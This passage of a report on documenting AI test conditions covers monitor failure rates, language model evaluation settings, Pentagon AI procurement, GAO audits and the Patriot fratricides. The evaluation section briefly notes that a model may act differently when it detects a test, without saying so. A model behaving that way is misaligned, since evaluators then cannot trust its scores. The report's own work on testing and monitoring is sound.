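The evaluator can also look for a cause by running the fielded detector on the original 50 snowy images. If it finds the same 20 vehicles, the model and processor probably haven't changed, and any real fall in the detection rate must come from what the camera now captures, such as deeper snow or different vehicles. More images would also help, but the evaluator would need about 150 in each sample to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 25%, so the original test of 50 is too small as well.

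Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. Even if nothing changed during a year, twelve independent monthly checks at the 5% standard would have a 46% chance of raising at least one false alarm. The evaluator could use a stricter standard for routine checks and treat a weaker result as a reason to collect more images.

### Why crews stop reporting failures

The 40 images had to be a random sample. If crews had sent them in because the detector missed something, the measured recall would have been close to zero whatever the true recall was. Crew reports are better for discovering kinds of failure that nobody thought to sample.

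The manual requires test organisations to document unexpected outcomes in the operational environment, but it doesn't say how a crew should report one. Reports may dwindle for several reasons. A crew seldom learns that the detector missed a vehicle, and the patrol that later meets the vehicle may not know a detector was involved. Writing a report takes time after a long flight, and a crew that gets no reply has little reason to write another. Some crews may fear blame for missing the vehicle themselves, or worry that the unit will lose a detector they like.

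A fall in the number of reports is hard to interpret because crews notice and report only some of the detector's misses. If the detector misses 100 vehicles in a month and crews notice ten and report half of those, the test desk gets five reports. Two reports the next month could mean a better detector, fewer flights or tired crews. The desk should at least count flights alongside reports. A button that saves the last 30 seconds of video, with the model version and camera angle, would remove most of the work of reporting a miss. The desk could then tell each crew what it found and whether the record will change.

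### Turning written conditions into automatic checks

Software can monitor for some changes between tests. *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (Kläs, 2018) separates three sources of uncertainty in a model's output: how well the model fits its task, the quality of the input, and whether the model is operating within the scope it was trained and validated for. Ordinary tests measure the model's fit, and automatic checks can help with input quality and scope.

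A range check compares a measurement, such as altitude or camera angle, with the limits in the record. It is simple and predictable, but it would not detect nets over the vehicles.

An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs that are unlike the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a Chinese traffic sign in front of a car built for the European market. Other methods look for drift, a change in the inputs as a whole. SafeML, for example, measures the statistical distance between the training data and recent field data. *Keep your Distance* (2022) points out that the original method has no threshold for deciding when the distance is too large. The Department of Defense manual requires "timely detection of data drift" but also doesn't say how much drift matters. An evaluator could set the threshold by finding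 the distance at which recall begins to fall.

Kläs and other researchers at the Fraunhofer institute in Germany developed the uncertainty wrapper, which is separate software around an existing model. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) explains its two parts. The first uses a decision tree to sort inputs by factors such as rain or darkness into groups with similar error rates, and gives a cautious estimate of each group's error rate. The second estimates the probability that the system is outside its intended scope, for instance from its GPS position. The wrapper then combines the two estimates.

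Such a wrapper is close to a handover record in software form. In daytime snow, the vehicle detector's wrapper might warn that the detector misses up to 72% of vehicles, the upper end of the test's interval for the miss rate. Jöckel and colleagues tried a wrapper on models that identify cells in blood samples from 100 healthy donors. For one cell type, using a more detailed set of factors reduced the error of the wrapper's estimates by about 10%. They didn't build the part that checks scope, because all the samples were within scope.

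Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, show how much a scope check can contribute to a safety argument. They count every use outside the scope as a failure, since nobody can test a representative sample of everything that lies outside. If $p_{\text{test}}$ is the failure rate within scope, $p_{\text{out}}$ the share of uses outside it and $d$ the share of those that the check catches, then

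$$p_{\text{fail}}\le p_{\text{test}}(1-p_{\text{out}})+p_{\text{out}}(1-d).$$

In one example, a system that recognises stop signs in Germany may miss at most 0.2% of them without a warning. If 0.05% of uses are out of scope and nothing catches them, tests must show a failure rate of no more than 0.15%. A GPS check that detects cars crossing the border would catch about half of the out-of-scope uses and raise this limit to about 0.175%.

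Developers can estimate $d$ for a GPS check, but Kläs and colleagues know of no sound way to do so for an advanced out-of-distribution detector. Developers can measure how often the detector flags ordinary inputs, but they have no representative sample of out-of-distribution inputs from which to estimate the share it would catch. Kläs and colleagues recommend such detectors as a last line of defence but do not count them in the calculation.

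### How often monitors fail

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three monitors on a model that finds runways in images from a landing aircraft. A range check covered the aircraft's position and attitude. An input monitor looked for unusual brightness, saturation, detail or edges. A model monitor compared the model's internal signals with those from correct detections. The model made an error on 202 of every 1,000 images. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, gives how many of these errors each monitor would have caught if it had rejected the same number of images at random.

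| Monitor | Faulty images caught, of 202 | Good images rejected, of 798 | Faulty images caught at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Range check | 46 | 159 | 41 |
| Input monitor | 41 | 150 | 39 |
| Model monitor | 40 | 66 | 21 |
| All three | 97 | 311 | 82 |

Together, the monitors caught about half of the faulty images, which was little better than chance. The error rate among the images they accepted was about 18%, compared with 20% without monitors. Only the model monitor was clearly better than random rejection.

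When Dario and colleagues added noise to the images, the input monitor caught every faulty one, but only by rejecting almost every image. With a moderate frosted blur, it caught fewer faulty images than random rejection would have. They chose these simple monitors to illustrate the categories, and concluded that such monitors still reject too many good images for safety-critical use.

Missed objects are particularly hard to catch because the detector may produce no candidate at all, leaving no confidence score to check (*TRIM*, 2026). *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor trained to predict when a detector has missed a person, by comparing the detector's internal signals with those of a second, general-purpose vision model. At a setting with 5% false alarms, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted,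 compared with 64.3% in all images. The monitor helped much less in bad weather, where the share found rose from 66.1% to 71.4%, and on six unfamiliar kinds of image, including sketches and tattoos, where it rose from 29.1% to 34.2%.

Standard out-of-distribution detectors were barely better than chance at predicting misses on the familiar images. They can also fail to detect unfamiliar inputs, which is their intended purpose. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A common method that looks for unusual internal signals could hardly tell the dogs from the familiar classes, because training had never required the classifier to distinguish dogs from cats.

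A monitor can do better when it checks a specific rule. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes a driving monitor that tracks objects over time and raises an alarm if, for example, a nearby pedestrian vanishes from the detector's output without leaving the area. It caught 29 of 31 silent failures and raised no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios. Because there were so few failures, the 95% interval for its detection rate is wide, from about 79% to 98%. A similar rule could help the drone crews when the detector loses a vehicle it has already found, but not when it misses the vehicle from the start.

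A monitor therefore needs its own entry in the handover record, listing its test conditions, the share of failures it caught and its false alarm rate. Crews also need to know that the detector can fail without a warning from the monitor. A monitor as poor as the three in the runway test would probably not be worth adding to the vehicle detector, because crews would soon ignore it.

### Machine-readable records

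Checks like these require the record's limits to be machine-readable. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a structured file that lists what an AI system may do, what it must not do and when it must ask a person. Each card has a version number and can include validity dates, and software can show what changed between two versions. A card for the vehicle detector could require a commander's approval before a crew relies on the detector in rain, and the drone's software could block the detector from starting if its card has expired.

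The evidence for the proposal so far is a file format, a program that checks whether a card is complete and consistent, and worked examples from banking, medical triage and drone mission planning. These show that the format can express such rules, but not that users make fewer mistakes with it. The program also can't check whether a limit on the card is true. If the evaluator enters 40% for snow and the real figure has fallen to 25%, the card will still pass.

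## Recording test conditions for language models with open-ended uses

The vehicle detector does one job, so its developers and crews could describe its operating conditions with five factors. A language model, which responds to text with more text, can do so many jobs that nobody can list them all. An officer might use one model to draft an email, compare two contracts and summarise a report on fuel stocks, and another officer will word the same requests differently.

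Suppose a supplier tests a summarising tool for military staff on 200 English reports and advertises that it succeeded on 96% of them. An intelligence unit then uses the tool to summarise intercepted conversations of foreign forces, which another program has transcribed and translated into English. The tool still receives English text, so nothing on the screen looks unusual, but the text now has several speakers, gaps where the recording was poor, and names spelled three different ways.

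The supplier can't obtain real intercepts or foresee every buyer, so its tests will rarely resemble any one buyer's use, even if it has done nothing wrong. The unit therefore has to produce part of the evidence itself.

### The conditions behind a score

Ten settings with three values each would form 405 pairs, which an evaluator could cover in the same way as the detector's 101. An evaluator can record every setting, but can only sample the tasks, documents and wording because they have no such limit.

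The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published most of the settings below in *Best Practice* (2026), its guidance for outside evaluators. The group's ten members include the United States, Britain and the European Union. The language, data cut-off and network settings are additions for the intelligence unit.

| Condition | What to record | Why it matters |
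| --- | --- | --- |
| Model version | The exact version, who hosts it and any compression | Two hosts can run the same model with different abilities |
| System prompt | The full standing instructions that the tool adds to every request | A line such as "be brief" may remove a key fact |
| Tools and documents | Web search, file access and any reference documents | A model with web access may find the test's answers online |
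| Sampling and effort | The randomness setting and how much the model reasons before it answers | More reasoning usually helps but costs more |
| Attempts | How many tries the model had, and how the evaluator combined them | The best of three tries looks better than one |
| Safety filters | Whether they were on | A filter may block a report about explosives |
| Grader | A person or a model, with the marking guide | A lenient grader raises the score |
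| Language | The original language, and who or what translated it | The translation may already be wrong |
| Data cut-off | The date when the training data end | The model may not know newer names, and may have seen older test questions |
| Network | Public, unclassified government or classified | The version, tools and filters may all differ |

The harness, the software that runs and marks the test, also belongs in the record. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that scores on nominally identical tests can differ by up to 20 percentage points. In one case, researchers at the AI company Hugging Face found conflicting scores for the same Llama model on the same exam questions, and after a long investigation traced the conflict to different harnesses.

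The number of attempts can matter almost as much. Suppose the supplier let the summarising tool try each report three times and counted a success if any of the three summaries was acceptable. That is how it got 192 out of 200, or 96%, when it got only 168, or 84%, on the first attempt. An analyst normally asks once. Given three summaries, the analyst would have to read the report to find the good one, which is the work the tool was meant to save.

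If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

$$1-(1-p)^k .$$

With $p=0.84$ and $k=3$, the formula gives 99.6%. The supplier's 96% is lower because some reports are harder than others, and the tool failed all three times on eight of them. So an evaluator can't use the formula to convert a three-attempt score into a one-attempt score, and has to ask for the original counts.

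The same request can produce different answers even when the randomness setting is zero, partly because of how the host groups requests. A model may also behave differently when something in the input suggests a test. The International Network advises evaluators to report any sign that a model has detected a test, but warns that a model may detect one without mentioning it. Documents from a unit's own files probably contain fewer clues that suggest a test than a public set of exam questions does.

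### What the reporting standards add

NIST released a draft on this subject, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as a set of voluntary practices for choosing tests, running them and reporting the results. NIST wrote the draft mainly for technical staff, but also invited comments from procurement specialists and others who read test reports. The International Network's guidance builds on this draft.

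Two of the network's recommendations would help a military unit directly. The first is that evaluators adjust their prompts on one set of documents and report results on another, just as developers keep validation and test data apart. The second is to compare a few early results with the developer's published scores, since a host can accidentally run a model in a degraded state. That check is especially useful on a classified network, where the unit has no other copy of the model to compare it with.

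The guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, and it refers readers elsewhere for much of what they need to test agents. An evaluator could follow it perfectly and still not explain to an analyst what the score means. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, part of a related series, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada asks evaluators to begin with the purpose of the test and the contexts of use it should inform. For the summarising tool, the stated context might be "English staff reports", and the intelligence unit would see the mismatch at once.

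The strictest checklist, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), covers a different kind of test, which measures whether a model could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents. It draws on consultations with 23 experts and lists what developers should report, including the exact model version, the safety measures active during the test, the grader, the number of runs, the uncertainty in the results and a comparison with humans. Developers should also report how long they allowed for interpreting the results before release, which matters to any buyer with a deadline.

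McCaslin and colleagues set a standard only for reporting tests, so a report could satisfy every item and still describe a poor test. They found that developers often omit basic details or change published tests without explaining how. OpenAI, for instance, turned a multiple-choice biology test into open-ended questions for its o3 model, to make it harder and more realistic. The change was reasonable, but it would mislead a reader who compared the score with earlier multiple-choice scores.

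They suggest that the developer show secret details to an independent body, which then confirms in the public report that it has seen them. In a classified programme, an evaluator with clearance could likewise confirm in the unclassified record that the unit tested the tool on real intercepts, without describing them.

### System cards as handover records

Developers of large language models usually publish a system card, a longer document similar to a model card, when they release a model. The term has no fixed meaning. Anthropic's system cards cover a model's capabilities, its safety tests and the decision to release it. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, from the newsletter tairc, describes an OpenAI card that covered a large configuration but focused its tests on particular models within it. An analyst whose tool switches between several models might find that the card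 is mostly about one of them.

A typical card identifies the model the developer tested, describes the broad abilities and hazards the tests found, and lists the safeguards the developer thought necessary. That helps someone choose between models, but the analyst could not learn from it whether the model confuses speakers in a translated conversation, how it responds to the unit's system prompt, or whether the copy on the classified network has the same settings.

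Scores from tests for dangerous abilities can also mislead, because they are closer to an upper limit than to a typical result. Evaluators adjust the prompts and settings to get the best performance they can, since underestimating the danger would be worse than overestimating it. An analyst with ten minutes and a standard prompt will probably get worse results from the same model.

Cards may also have become less informative. tairc's *What an Accessible AI Transparency Report Should Look Like* reports that the average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The largest gaps included training data and what happens after release. The index measures disclosure in general, so its scores can't be used to determine how many cards lack the information a field user needs.

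Military versions add another difficulty because the public model's card may not describe them. TechRadar's *Pentagon rolls out ChatGPT and Grok built for 'warfighter needs'* covers two, ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, which their makers tailored for military users. One US official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, GenAI.mil, offered no way to build agents or connect a model to an inbox. The article's photograph shows sailors learning to build agents in July, so access may vary between users. If a developer tested a model with tools that the official doesn't have, the official shouldn't expect the same results.

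### The 30-day goal

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of Defense, signed an AI strategy that puts time pressure on this record-keeping. In it, the Department of War (2026) directs its AI office to arrange deliveries with vendors so that the latest models can be deployed within 30 days of their public release. The strategy makes this ability a "primary procurement criterion" for future models, but it doesn't order every unit to adopt every model in that time.

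On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, the maker of Grok. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), the agreements cover networks for secret data and for the most highly classified systems. Some contracts were unfinished, and the Pentagon gave no dates for the models' availability. Approval for a network is not evidence that a model does a particular task well, because a model can be secure enough to hold intercepts and still summarise them badly.

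The Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) objected in July that the department had released no meaningful information about contractual limits on misuse or about how the military uses AI tools. The letter was about oversight rather than accuracy, but the same lack of information prevents evaluators outside the department from designing realistic tests for uses they don't know about.

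President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It orders agencies to revise their buying procedures within 120 days so that they can quickly acquire the most advanced models from several vendors. Defence and intelligence leaders also have 120 days, until early October, to submit standard test methods for review. Agencies will publish these methods only "where appropriate". The memorandum also calls for an AI test range if Congress funds it.

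Two other provisions could help operators more directly. One requires training on the capabilities and limitations of current AI. The other requires agencies to ensure that companies cannot materially change a system that forces depend on unless the government knows and approves. If agencies enforce this second provision, a supplier could not replace the model behind the summarising tool without approval. But an official in Washington could approve the change without the unit knowing, so the contract should still require notice to users.

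The Pentagon has also looked for a way to test models faster. As Peck reported in Military Times, the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked industry in March for an evaluation harness. The harness would test each new model on tasks from particular missions as soon as the model came out. It would simulate poor networks and attacks, compare people working with AI against people alone and AI alone, and give decision makers results they could easily understand and act on. This is close to what a good handover record needs, but the request doesn't show that anyone has built such a harness.

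### Is 30 days enough?

Supporters of the goal think delay is itself a danger. Hegseth treats military AI as a race in his strategy, and argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy would keep testing models through use, with feedback from operators within days and frequent updates. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told Vincent and other reporters that relying on one vendor had been a mistake, because the lead in the industry changed every month and that vendor might have fallen behind. The Pentagon was then replacing Anthropic's models on classified systems after a dispute over limits on their use.

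Officials lose time when government systems lag behind commercial ones. The official who couldn't build agents on GenAI.mil estimated that 20 minutes with a commercial model at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. This is one anonymous estimate, and the official blamed missing features, not old models, so faster model updates alone might not close the gap. Still, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the platform had almost 1.7 million users by July, so saving each of them even a little time would matter. A slow test can also produce a useless record, for example if it takes nine months and the supplier retires the model in the eighth.

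Michael also said that users of Maven, which now helps the military select targets, liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster. The unit could reasonably want a fast model that its users like, but people can prefer a fluent summary that contains an error, so the unit would also need to know how often the summaries are right.

Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, welcome the removal of many barriers to adoption but argue that the department lacks the staff, infrastructure and policy to evaluate models at the new speed. Unlike narrow systems, which did one task and stayed fixed, generative models do many tasks and change constantly. In their view, if evaluators have to rush, nobody finds out how a model fails before it is fielded. Operators who then discover the failures themselves stop trusting the model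 and work around it, which defeats the purpose of fielding it quickly.

Some of their evidence is weaker than their argument. Their figures for how often models invent facts come from an April 2025 paper, so the figures describe models that have since been replaced. They also write that Memorandum 11 mandates deployment within a month, but its published text sets no such deadline. They are partly right that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance. It names the officials who must submit test methods, but not who must test each model.

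In practice, new products have taken longer than 30 days to arrive. *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026) reported the plan in June. The product arrived on 31 August, after what *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) described as months of security testing. An update to a product already on the platform might go faster. Security tests don't measure whether the product summarises well, so a delay of several months doesn't mean that anyone spent those months testing it on the users' tasks.

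Both sides could accept a division of labour. Thirty days is far too short to examine everything a general model might do, but it may be enough to test it on one important task if the unit has prepared its documents before the model arrives. The strategy also creates a board that can waive some testing rules, so it matters more that someone close to the work runs such a test.

### What federal buyers have to request

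The Department of Defense manual on AI tests doesn't cover generative models, so the main federal rules on documentation for language models are in the White House budget office's memo on unbiased AI, M-26-04. Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025) explains that the memo tells agencies to request model cards, which must summarise the training process, the known risks and the model's benchmark scores. Agencies must also request resources for users, which may be tutorials or developer guides, and a feedback channel, which may be a general inbox.

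These documents could meet the memo's terms without helping the intelligence unit. They could report a benchmark score without the number of attempts or the system prompt. A tutorial may teach an analyst to write a better request without mentioning translated conversations. The feedback channel is for outputs that violate the memo's principles of truthfulness and neutrality, and it is unclear whether a summary that names the wrong speaker would count as a violation.

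Agencies may ask what changes another company has made to the model. According to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*, the requirements also cover a language model inside a larger product, so a supplier can't avoid them by selling the model as part of a summarising tool. They don't apply to models an agency obtains under a free, open-source licence, though the White House still expects agencies to check those before use. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Crowell & Moring notes that agencies must add the terms to existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and that the guidance expires in December 2027.

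The memo excludes national security systems, and the classified network that holds the intercepts is one. The budget office only encourages agencies to follow the memo for such systems, so the network's users have no right under it even to a model card. The memo might cover an unclassified office tool, depending on what staff use it for. Memorandum 11 ordered a separate policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days, with reporting requirements, and asked that it resemble the civilian rules where appropriate. The civilian rules govern how agencies use AI, so under a policy modelled on them, the documents that vendors must provide may still depend on each contract.

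### A record for the summarising tool

The intelligence unit should therefore run its own short acceptance test to decide whether to use the tool and for what. NIST has drafted the TEVV-Athlon framework for organisations that want to build such tests, though the unit can manage with something simpler. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the framework as a four-stage alternative to one-size-fits-all tests.

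The unit collects 80 old intercepts and uses 20 to improve its system prompt. It tests the tool on the other 60 and on 40 ordinary English reports. The English reports show whether the tool works as well on the classified network as it did for the supplier. Without them, the unit couldn't tell whether a poor result came from the intercepts or from the installation.

Two linguists who know the original language mark each summary. A summary passes if it contains every key fact, invents nothing and attributes each statement to the right speaker. The record keeps the supplier's evidence separate from the unit's.

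| Condition | Supplier's evidence | Unit's acceptance test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents | 200 English reports | 40 English reports and 60 translated intercepts |
| Model and network | Version 4.1, public network | Version 4.1, classified network |
| System prompt | Supplier's, not disclosed | Unit's, attached |
| Tools | None | None |
| Attempts | Best of three | One |
| Safety filters | On | On, with the supplier's government settings |
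| Sampling and effort | Not disclosed | Default randomness, medium effort |
| Grader | A language model, not checked against people | Two linguists |
| Language | Written in English | Written in English, or machine-translated from one language |
| Data cut-off | January 2026; some reports were already public | January 2026; all documents are newer or were never public |
| Result, with 95% interval | 96% (92–98%); first attempt only, 84% (78–88%) | English reports: 33 of 40, 82.5% (68–91%). Intercepts: 36 of 60, 60% (47–71%) |

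The unit scored 82.5% on English reports, close to the supplier's 84% on first attempts, so the installation is probably not badly broken. But the prompt, network and grader all changed, so their effects could have cancelled out, and 40 reports are too few to rule out a fall of 10 points. The unit scored 22.5 points lower on intercepts than on English reports, and chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 2% of the time.

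The 24 failures are more useful than the percentage. In nine, the translation was already wrong and the tool summarised it faithfully. A better language model wouldn't fix those, but a better translation program might. In the other 15, the tool made the mistake itself. It named the wrong speaker in seven, turned a guess into a fact in five (such as "maybe Thursday" into "Thursday") and left out a key fact in three.

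An analyst needs only a short version:

> **Summarising tool, model 4.1, classified network**
>
> This notice is valid until 1 March 2027, or until anyone changes the model, the system prompt, the safety filters or the translation program.

| Documents | What to expect | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English staff reports | **Tested, fair.** About 8 summaries in 10 are right. | Check names, dates and numbers against the report before you forward a summary. |
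| Translated intercepts, language A | **Tested, poor.** About 6 in 10 are right. Wrong summaries read as smoothly as right ones. | Use summaries only to choose what to read first. Never quote one or discard an intercept because of one. Check who spoke and how sure they were. Ask a linguist to check any important passage against the recording. |
| Other languages, or several intercepts at once | **Not tested.** | Read the full translation. Send examples to the test desk. |

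If each linguist spends 20 minutes on each of the 100 summaries, the marking takes about 67 hours in total, or less than one working week for each of them. That fits into 30 days if the linguists are free. They can reuse their lists of key facts for the next model, which should make the marking faster. They will also need some new intercepts, because the unit may have adjusted its prompt after studying the old failures, and the tool's score on the old test set would then overstate how well it works.

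## How defence programmes have used and neglected these records

Most military test records are secret, so the public learns about them mainly from auditors, accident inquiries and officials' remarks. This evidence includes clear cases of neglect and a few where people acted on what a test had found. It also has large gaps, but these don't show that nobody kept records.

### Ten projects in the October 2026 audit

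GAO published its review of "responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy, on 14 October 2026. A 2021 memo sets out six tenets for the approach, and a 2022 plan divides the work into 64 tasks. GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon, from the Army to Cyber Command, and asked each about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI.

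The survey ran from June to August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). GAO warned that ten cases can't show how common a problem is across the department. The survey covered fewer than 3% of the 378 uses of AI that officials had counted by February 2026, and officials thought the real total was higher.

| Question | Answers for the ten projects |
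| --- | --- |
| Has your office identified risks in operational use? | Six yes, four no |
| Will someone monitor the outputs continuously after deployment? | Seven yes, three don't know |
| Do any of the project's requirements match the six tenets? | Four said none did |

Some of these answers are less alarming than they look. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some projects were at an early stage. A team that is years from fielding a system may reasonably not know who will monitor it. Czyz also pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, not a binding instruction (NPR, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). So the four projects whose requirements matched none of the tenets hadn't necessarily broken a rule.

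The four offices that had identified no risks are more worrying. According to the Pentagon's own test frameworks, no operational test can cover every condition, so a team with a system close to use should be able to name at least one condition it hasn't tested. A team that can't name one probably hasn't looked for any.

NPR and EconoTimes report findings about oversight, requirements, risks and monitoring. Neither outlet mentions model cards or data cards, and both give totals for the ten projects, with no separate result for target recognition. The survey is therefore weak evidence about handover records. An official could have given the reassuring answer to all three questions even if nobody had told operators about the model's limits.

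Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an unsigned blog post on the review, describes two written answers that bear more directly on the subject. The Air Force respondent complained that vendors' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. An evaluator without that information can't write a proper data card. The Marine Corps respondent reported that the department's responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where a target recogniser is quite likely to be.

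The office that could help these teams is very small. The Pentagon authorised ten posts for its Responsible AI Division in 2023, but only three were filled in February 2026. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The division's job includes building trust through "rigorous assessment", tests and monitoring across at least 378 uses of AI.

A council that coordinates this work across the department also stopped meeting from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems that collaboration could have helped with. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were still unfinished.

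The department accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage. It had done neither by 22 October, only eight days after the review came out.

### Lessons that nobody had to write down

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examined how the Department of Defense and three civilian agencies buy AI. It covered 13 purchases, and the auditors read 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025. The four defence purchases were Maven, an Air Force chatbot, targeting software for a new Army combat vehicle, and Project Linchpin, through which the Army buys AI infrastructure and test services.

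None of the four agencies had a policy requiring officials to collect lessons from these purchases, such as which testing terms or data rights had worked, and officials said this was why they didn't do so systematically. Many had worked out on their own how to buy AI, and told GAO that other buyers' lessons and ready-made contract terms would have helped. All four agreed to change their policies.

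The clearest case of neglect was at a civilian agency, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which used a model to find damaged buildings in aerial images after disasters. Its officials found that the model had difficulty distinguishing between types of dwelling, and they expected errors in regions that looked different from those in the training images. They gave the vendor suggestions for improving the model but didn't document them.

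FEMA then kept the vendor for another 12 months. GAO warned that other FEMA staff around the country, who could use the same contract, might not benefit from what the first users had learned. FEMA has since retired the system. A handover record would list the trouble with dwellings as a known failure and the unfamiliar regions as an untested condition, and writing down both would have taken a few minutes.

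The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) tried software that looked for signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey responses, and dropped it in January 2023 because it didn't improve on existing tools enough to justify its cost. Nobody documented why, although the VA was buying several other AI tools for suicide prevention. Records should cover systems rejected for poor performance as well as those put into use, because someone else may be about to buy something similar.

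Haste can also prevent anyone from gathering the evidence. For another FEMA system, which helped write plans for reducing damage from disasters, officials used an existing contract because a new one would have missed their deadlines. Under the existing contract, they couldn't require the vendor to run tests after the award.

In 2022, the Pentagon planned a toolkit to make this easier for its own buyers, with standard contract clauses on tests, performance monitoring and data rights. The toolkit was reportedly still under development in September 2025. The contract templates the Pentagon issued in October 2026 may provide some of what is missing.

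### Maven in the snow

Like the invented vehicle detector, the real Project Maven system has had trouble with snow. In 2024 Bloomberg published figures from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which had used Maven in exercises for several years. Soldiers identified a tank correctly about 84% of the time and Maven about 60%. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell to 30% or less.

These figures have the same weakness as Simpson's 25% for the Air Force's missile recogniser. Without a definition of "identified correctly", a reader can't tell whether Maven missed most of the tanks in snow or raised mostly false alarms. A crew would need to search the video by eye in the first case and check each alarm in the second. The figures also describe models from 2024 or earlier, so they may not apply to Maven now.

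The figures show that somebody had compared Maven's results in different weather and was willing to talk about it. It is not public whether analysts in other units received the figure for snow.

Officials told GAO that the department first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible. Maven's managers then found that they couldn't hold vendors accountable for each week's deliveries. They have since added measures of model performance to the requirements for follow-on contracts, so they can compare what vendors deliver with what users need. They also gave small contracts to several vendors and tested the results before committing to larger purchases.

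This is the best example in either audit of a defence programme that learned from its own experience with AI, though the people who benefited were buyers. GAO doesn't say whether the new measures treat snow and clear weather separately, or whether the results reach the analysts who look at the alarms.

The need for such results has grown with Maven's use. Kane and Chaudhry describe how US Central Command used a language model through Maven during the 2026 campaign against Iran to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. American forces made about 13,000 strikes in 38 days. These numbers measure speed and volume but not how often the targets were correct.

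### The Patriot shootings of 2003

In March 2003, twelve years after the clock error at Dhahran, a Patriot battery in the Iraq war shot down a British Tornado and killed both of its crew. In April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. The Patriot's software classified objects automatically, and its crews had seconds to decide whether to trust it, although it was not AI in the modern sense.

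The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, set up a task force to examine the Patriot's performance and published a summary of its findings in January 2005. The task force found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft worked very poorly in the war. A ground station sends a coded radio signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The task force also found that the same shortfalls had already appeared in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had pushed hard enough for a fix.

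This is documented neglect of a known limit. People had repeatedly seen the failure in realistic conditions before the war. The summary doesn't show what each crew had been told, but the Patriot was deployed in the war with an operating method that relied on the faulty equipment.

The task force also criticised the Patriot's operating procedure, which was largely automatic, and crews learned to trust the software. That made sense for the attack its designers had in mind, with many missiles arriving at once. But in 2003 the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Nearly everything in the sky was friendly, so even a tiny rate of misidentification was dangerous.

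The task force estimated that Patriot units had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. Suppose there were two million, and that the chance of a fatal error was one in a million each time. The expected number of friendly aircraft shot down would be

$$2{,}000{,}000\times\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}=2 .$$

Testers would have needed about three million independent trials without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that the error rate was below one in a million. No test programme could fly that many, so better test data alone would not have solved the problem. The task force wanted crews to have more control over the system. Crews could have learned why from a useful record containing a line such as "The software assumes a heavy missile attack. If most aircraft nearby are friendly, confirm each target by another means."

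The Royal Air Force's inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found a similar mismatch. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the crew fired in self-defence. The inquiry found that the computer's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they were based on threats worldwide rather than those Iraq was known to have. The crew's training had also focused on generic threats and had not taught them to recognise false alarms.

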